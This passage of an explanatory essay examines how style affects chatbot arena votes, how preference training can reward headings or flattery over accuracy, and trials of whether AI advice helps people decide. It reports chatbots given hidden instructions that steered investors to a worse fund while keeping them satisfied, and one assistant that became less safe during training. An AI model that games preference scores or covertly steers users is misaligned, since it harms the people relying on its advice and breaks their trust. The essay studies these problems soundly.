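Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the amount of bold text. Each γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. A computer finds the β and γ values that together best fit all the votes. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) explains that the new β values are meant to show how the models would rank if they all wrote in the same style.

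For example, suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If A's longer answers and extra bold text multiply its odds by 1.3, the adjusted odds are 1.5 ÷ 1.3 = 1.15. We would then expect A to win only 54% of votes if both models wrote in the same style.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) applied this method to what was then the best-known arena. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the features measured.

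The adjustment can remove credit for real quality along with credit for style. If voters ignored style and always chose the answer with more sound suggestions, length would still predict their votes and get a positive γ, because answers with more suggestions are usually longer. The adjustment would then remove credit that a model earned by being thorough. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it longer and may also make it more accurate. Arena, as the site is now called, gives a similar warning about its adjustment for sentiment, because better answers may also have a more positive tone.

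It can also remove too little. If nobody measures warmth, any votes that a model wins by sounding warm remain in its β.

The largest recent test, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed 137,293 votes on answers in French from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. When the study adjusted only for formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. When it also adjusted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the figure fell to 11%, enough to turn an even contest into a win rate of about 53%. A more varied vocabulary was associated with a larger increase in the odds, 17%.

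Bold text seemed to matter more for advice. Among 2,618 requests for advice, it was associated with 39% higher odds of winning, or about a 58% chance in an otherwise even contest. Zilinskas and colleagues found these requests with a simple keyword rule and did not check its accuracy, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell by 48 places, and GPT-5.3, which writes more concisely, rose by 43. The new ranking did not agree better with tests that have right answers, as it should have if the adjustment had removed only bias. For the 38 models that also had a score on a broad index of capability, the correlation with that index was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. These differences could be due to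 chance, but they are no evidence that the adjusted ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

The separate γ values are even less reliable than the ranking, because long answers also tend to have more bold text and lists, which makes the effects hard to separate. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, fitted the same kind of model to two rounds of votes. Bold text had a clear effect only in the first round, and length only in the second. Voters' tastes probably didn't change that much between rounds. Zilinskas and colleagues and Li and colleagues both call for experiments that vary the presentation at random, which would bring researchers back to rewriting answers.

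### When votes train the next model

Developers also train models on people's preferences, as Steyvers and colleagues pointed out. The first step is often a preference model, which gives each answer a score r and learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. It usually relies on the same formula as the arenas:

**P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)**

The developers then train the language model to write answers with higher scores, so anything that raises the score, such as headings or flattery, can become more common.

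A bonus that every answer receives cancels out when the formula subtracts one answer's score from the other's. A bias towards AI-style text would therefore have little effect on training if both answers had that style to the same degree. The bias causes problems when the answers differ in style. Adding headings is easier than getting the facts right, so training may increase the use of headings before it improves accuracy.

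Huang and colleagues studied this process with real votes. They had ten AI systems each train an assistant from the same base model. People at a conference and online then compared the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. In votes with a clear winner, the longer answer won 72% of the time. Each AI system then received the votes on its own assistant and had three days to improve it.

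The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved most. Its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Its rating rose from 207 points below a reference model, NVIDIA's own version of the assistant, to 35 points below, which means its expected share of the vote against the reference rose from about 23% to 45%. These ratings are already adjusted for length and formatting, so if the adjustment works, the gain comes from something else. Some of it may well be better content, since a 61-token answer has little room for reasons or warnings.

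Eight of the ten assistants gained on the reference model in the adjusted ratings, but their scores on tests of capability changed little. The two kinds of change showed little relationship (a correlation of −0.19), though with only ten assistants that figure is very imprecise. People may also have valued improvements that the tests don't measure, such as a more useful answer to an everyday question. Even so, a developer who looked only at the votes could easily have concluded that the assistants had become more capable.

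One assistant, trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, became less safe during the same three days. Its score on a test of whether a model helps with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5, where higher scores are worse. Nothing links this change to the votes in particular, but the votes did not prevent it.

Replacing human voters with language models does not solve the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared the preferences of language models acting as judges with more concrete measures of how well models behaved, and found no correlation. *WorldPM* (2025) studied preference models trained on human choices. Length was again the main style factor, but the results suggest that such models gradually overcome the bias towards longer answers.

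Developers could also use style-swapped texts in training. They would give the preference model the same seven suggestions for Ruth with and without headings and label the pair a tie, so that headings alone wouldn't raise a response's score. But they would first need to test whether headings help people follow the advice, because if they do, a tie is the wrong label.

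## Do highly rated answers lead to better decisions?

Votes and ratings measure how much people like an answer. Ruth could like the model's reply and never try it, or follow every suggestion and sleep no better. Most of the experiments described so far measured only whether people liked the advice, not whether they used it or benefited from it. Tests in which people rate answers of known accuracy come closer to measuring benefit, but the raters still don't have to act on the answers.

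### How far advice moves people

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure use directly with the weight on advice, mentioned earlier:

**weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)**

Suppose someone first answers 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 120. The weight given to the advice is (120 − 100) ÷ (140 − 100) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

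The weight shows how much the advice influenced the person, but not whether it helped. The move from 100 to 120 cut the person's error from 30 to 10 if the right answer was 130, but increased it from 10 to 30 if the right answer was 90. The best weight on average depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are. If their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5 when both are usually about equally far off, and 0.8 when the adviser's typical error is half the person's.

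The meta-analysis of advice-taking described earlier found that people usually move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites a review by Bonaccio and Dalal in which this happened even when averaging the advice with their own answer would have been more accurate.

Researchers at City St George's, University of London, tested whether people who would rather not get advice from an AI also give its advice less weight. Their study was published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, and news reports covered it in November 2026. The Ukrainian news site Ракурс reported in *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей* ("Dislike of AI does not reduce its influence on people") that more than 1,250 people took part. They said which kind of adviser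 they wanted, made a first investment decision, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could then change their decision. They could win or lose real money.

Most participants in the three experiments preferred a human adviser, as people did in Osborne and Bailey's survey, but human and AI advice influenced their decisions equally. HeadTopics' *ロンドン大学シティ研究：否定的感情を持つ人でもAI助言に影響*, a Japanese summary of the experiments, adds that even people who strongly distrusted AI took its advice into account. The researchers compare this to learning, where someone may prefer watching a video but learn more from a text.

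The equal averages may hide differences between people. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* reports two earlier investment studies with 716 participants, who also used human and AI advice to a similar extent. But those with strong preferences made better use of information from the source they preferred. These two studies are probably among the three experiments in the newer research. Kappes led that research, and a conference poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two experiments with 138 and 578 people, or 716 in total.

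In other experiments, AI advice had more influence than human advice. Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, gave 1,176 people investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) report in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* that people followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often. None of these studies supports the idea that algorithm aversion protects people from bad AI advice.

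### Confident and wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues measured the effects of bad advice. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that was almost always wrong about these details. Its answer for Monica's vehicle was a Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo.

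When nothing was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with the AI answered 9.2% correctly. The AI raised people's confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

Another of the experiments, with 843 people, shows what happened to the lost answers. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The share of wrong answers below is 100% minus the other two shares.

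| | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no money at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

With the AI available, people almost stopped saying that they didn't know. They also gave fewer correct answers, so the AI must have led some of them away from answers they would otherwise have got right. People were a little more careful when money was at stake, consulting the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, but about three-quarters of their answers were still wrong. In the final experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, it reduced the share of questions people declined to answer from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake.

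These figures measure how much people lose when a model is wrong, not how often models are wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions because Step 3.5 Flash fails on them. They also tried GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which all got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often answered the others correctly. People who followed advice from a more accurate model would have gained.

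Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants had no easy way of knowing that, and anyone whose usual chatbot is generally right about films had a reason to trust this one too. The experiments are better evidence that people cannot tell when a model is wrong than that they are foolish to consult it.

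Futurism describes a similar experiment that also included correct advice. It studied "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for letting an AI's answer override one's own thinking. The 359 participants followed the AI's advice 92.7% of the time when it was correct and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Some of them would have reached the correct answers without help, so the 13-point gap probably overstates how well they could tell good advice from bad.

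Bad advice can also harm decisions more than good advice improves them. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanations. However, a trial this small could easily have missed a modest benefit.

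### Satisfied with the worse fund

Greubel and colleagues measured satisfaction and decision quality in the same experiment. Investors chose how much of a 100-unit income to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then picked one of two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units for each purchase and 3% of the final value. The amount an investor ends up with is:

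**final value = (amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × market growth**

For someone who invests 40 units per period, Fund A gives (40 − 2) × 0.91 = 34.6 and Fund B gives (40 − 6) × 0.97 = 33.0, before market growth. Growth multiplies both numbers equally, so Fund A is better for this person whatever the market does. Fund B is better for anyone who invests 67 units or more. Every choice was therefore right or wrong when the investor made it, but few people could tell which at a glance.

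Some investors discussed the choice with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, and others with another participant. A random draw determined which fund the adviser would promote. The chatbot had hidden instructions, and the human advisers earned a commission. The researchers presented one version of the chatbot as coming from the investor's bank and told those investors that the bank might profit from their choice.

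| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the other one | Average satisfaction with the advice, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 3.93 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 3.87 |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 3.55 |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Advice from the chatbots raised or lowered that share more than advice from the human advisers did. Bad advice also swayed investors who usually chose well on their own. Among those for whom Fund B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only 48.4% did after the neutral chatbot recommended Fund A.

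When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund instead of the better one, the share of investors choosing the better fund fell by more than 50 percentage points, but their satisfaction with the chatbot fell only from 4.08 to 3.75. That was still higher than the score for the average human adviser.

The more satisfying advisers also didn't lead to better choices overall. If we give the two directions equal weight, about 61% of investors with the neutral chatbot chose the better fund, compared with 63% with the bank's chatbot and 64% with a human adviser. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. They also depend on the random draw, which made the chatbot promote the worse fund about half the time. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini to find the better fund, it was right in 99% of 1,000 tests, so a chatbot without hidden instructions would probably have helped most people.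 But its users would have been only slightly more satisfied than those misled by a chatbot with hidden instructions.

Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt a firm to check its chatbot's advice. That might work for a bank comparing average satisfaction over thousands of customers, but it would do little for a single customer, who has nothing to compare their own impression with.

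Investors always knew which kind of adviser they had, so this experiment cannot show whether they were more satisfied with the chatbot because of what it said or because they knew it was a chatbot. Most of the human advisers were also amateurs. In a smaller test with 200 investors, professional financial advisers were almost as persuasive as the chatbots when they promoted the worse fund, and 38.4% of their investors chose the better one.

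### Three weeks after a conversation

Researchers can rarely calculate the right advice about someone's life, so they have to wait and see how the person gets on. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, did this in the GPT-4o trial by Luettgau and colleagues described at the start.

In eight of the trial's nine conditions, participants discussed a personal problem. In the ninth, the control, they talked about their hobbies. The eight conditions covered every combination of three settings: whether GPT-4o had detailed or minimal safety instructions, whether it gave concrete steps or general advice, and whether it could see the person's background and survey answers.

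About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. About three-quarters of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, a larger share than in the hobby group. Of the three settings, only access to personal information clearly affected this share, raising it from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were not noticeably more cautious when the advice had larger consequences or was harder to reverse. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

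Participants also rated how concrete, safe and valuable the advice was straight after the conversation. Once the researchers accounted for how strongly participants intended to follow the advice, these ratings did not reliably predict whether they did. The intention may already have reflected the ratings, so liking the advice may still have mattered. People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which fits poorly with the nurse experiment described earlier, where surprising health advice was less credible.

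Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group. By the follow-up, that gap had closed, with a difference of −0.02 on a combined score from ten questionnaires (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04).

People who followed the advice about their problems improved by 0.11 more on the same score than those who did not. A simpler analysis based only on this difference could have made the advice look effective, but the same comparison in the hobby group gave a difference of 0.17. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated or already improving, in which case they would have improved with almost any advice.

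The trial has several limits. Participants reported whether they had followed the advice, and they may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. People also sometimes misjudge what influenced them. HeadTopics mentions an earlier experiment in which 80% of participants said that ChatGPT's advice had not affected their moral judgements, although their answers showed that it had. The trial also tested only one conversation with one model, in a general sample of the public rather than people seeking help. A filter replaced harmful replies before anyone saw them, although only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received one.

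No group talked to a human adviser, so the trial cannot show whether GPT-4o's advice was better or worse than a friend's or a counsellor's. Every group had a conversation, so the trial also cannot show whether talking to GPT-4o was better than doing nothing.

### Good answers that users could not get

The Oxford-led trial by Bean and colleagues did include people who had no model to consult. Its three models named a relevant condition far more often on their own than people did when using them. People also had to decide what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. According to the University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), those with a model made no better decisions than those who relied on web searches or their own judgement.

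The researchers found three reasons for the gap. Users often did not know what information the model needed. In one scenario, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out, and a user describing it to a chatbot may leave out the detail that makes it an emergency. The models also gave very different answers to slightly different phrasings of the same question. Their replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart.

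Only the last of these problems has much to do with how people judge a reply, because a rater who reads a finished answer to a complete question would never encounter the other two. Even if Ruth's few hundred strangers rated the model's reply accurately, their ratings might not predict how well the model would advise someone who forgot to mention that they drink coffee all evening.

The participants were imagining symptoms they had read about. Real patients can notice new details and answer follow-up questions about their own bodies, so they might do better, or they might be too frightened to describe their symptoms clearly. The three models are now well behind the best ones. A newer model that asks more questions could help users decide what to mention, but measuring how much it helps would require another trial with real users.

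### What an outcome trial needs

Levari, Gilbert and Wilson's research on human advisers, which involved 8,693 people, is a good model for testing whether people's ratings of advice match its benefits. In one experiment, 100 people played Word Scramble, in which players have 60 seconds to form as many words as they can from a board of letters. They then wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people played one round. Some then received advice from a randomly chosen adviser, while the rest kept playing without advice.

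According to the Association for Psychological Science summary, players did better after receiving advice. The best performers thought they had given the best advice, and in *Tips From the Top* the people who received it agreed, although it helped no more than anyone else's. An experiment with darts had similar results. Advisers and advisees can therefore share a mistaken opinion of the advice, which only the game scores revealed. One explanation the researchers offer is that long advice can contain more than anyone can put into practice. The model's seven suggestions to Ruth might have had the same problem.

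In a trial of the two replies to Ruth, researchers would randomly give people with the same trouble sleeping the model's reply, the colleague's reply, or no reply until the trial is over. The group without a reply is essential because people tend to ask for help when a problem is at its worst. Ruth has had a bad month, and her next month would probably be a little better even if nobody answered her.

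Everyone who receives a reply would rate it immediately, before they know whether it works. Otherwise a good week's sleep could raise the rating, just as players in the robot experiment thought the robot was more benevolent when their own choices had turned out well. The researchers would then record how long people slept, ideally with a wrist sensor, and which suggestions they followed. The researchers would choose the main measure in advance so that they could not pick whichever result agreed with the ratings.

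If people rated the model's reply much higher but slept no longer after reading it, its results did not justify the higher rating. The trial would also need to show each reply under each label to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the name. If a label raised ratings but had no effect on sleep, that would be a bias. But if a doctor's name made people follow good advice more closely, they might sleep better, and part of the higher rating would be justified.

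Such a trial needs many more people than a rating study. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, a rough rule is:

**people needed in each group = 16 ÷ d²**

Detecting a medium difference in ratings (d = 0.5) takes about 64 people per group. A single message would probably have a much smaller effect on sleep, and detecting an effect of d = 0.1, for example, takes about 1,600 per group. A trial with 100 people per group could therefore find a clear difference in ratings but none in sleep because it had too few participants. Researchers should report the full range of effects consistent with the data before concluding that the ratings were wrong.

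Like a rating study, the trial would also need many questions and many replies. Levari and colleagues, for example, used advice from 100 people.

### Why outcomes can mislead too

A good decision can turn out badly. Ruth could follow sound advice and still get a bad result because her neighbour gets a noisy dog that week. Random assignment spreads such luck evenly over large groups, but a trial can still miss rare events. If one headache in a thousand is an emergency, an adviser who tells everyone to take a painkiller will have almost perfect results in a trial with 500 people. Judging each decision against a standard set by doctors, as Bean and colleagues did, would quickly show that this adviser misses emergencies. Greubel and colleagues removed luck by making one fund better in every possible market, but few real decisions have an option that is best whatever happens.

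Uneven compliance is another problem. If advice has no effect on people who ignore it, its average benefit is:

**average benefit = benefit when followed × share of people who follow it**

Suppose the colleague's two suggestions would give people 30 extra minutes of sleep a night and 80% follow them. The average gain is 24 minutes. The model's seven suggestions would give 40 extra minutes but are so demanding that only half the group follow them, so the average gain is 20 minutes. The colleague's advice is better for the group as a whole, although the model's is better for someone who will carry it out.

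It is safer to compare everyone who received each reply than only those who followed it, because the half who managed seven suggestions may be unusually determined. The hobby group in Luettgau and colleagues' trial shows how misleading it can be to compare only those who followed the advice. Separately reporting the share who followed each reply lets readers see whether advice failed because it was wrong or because people could not stick to it.

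Some outcomes also take too long to observe. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that relying on a general-purpose AI for investment advice could leave someone who invested £100,000 up to £42,000 worse off after 20 years. Most of the models tested recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, although the advisers' fees cancelled out much of their advantage. No one has followed a language model's advice for 20 years, so such figures have to be calculated from assumptions about markets. Even a trial lasting a few months may end after most users have moved on to a newer model.

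Researchers can shorten the wait by measuring something that changes sooner. In Ruth's case, they could check after two weeks whether she is getting up at the same time every morning. Getting up at a regular time would be reasonable evidence of benefit only if earlier trials had shown that people who receive and follow this advice sleep better than similar people who do not receive it.
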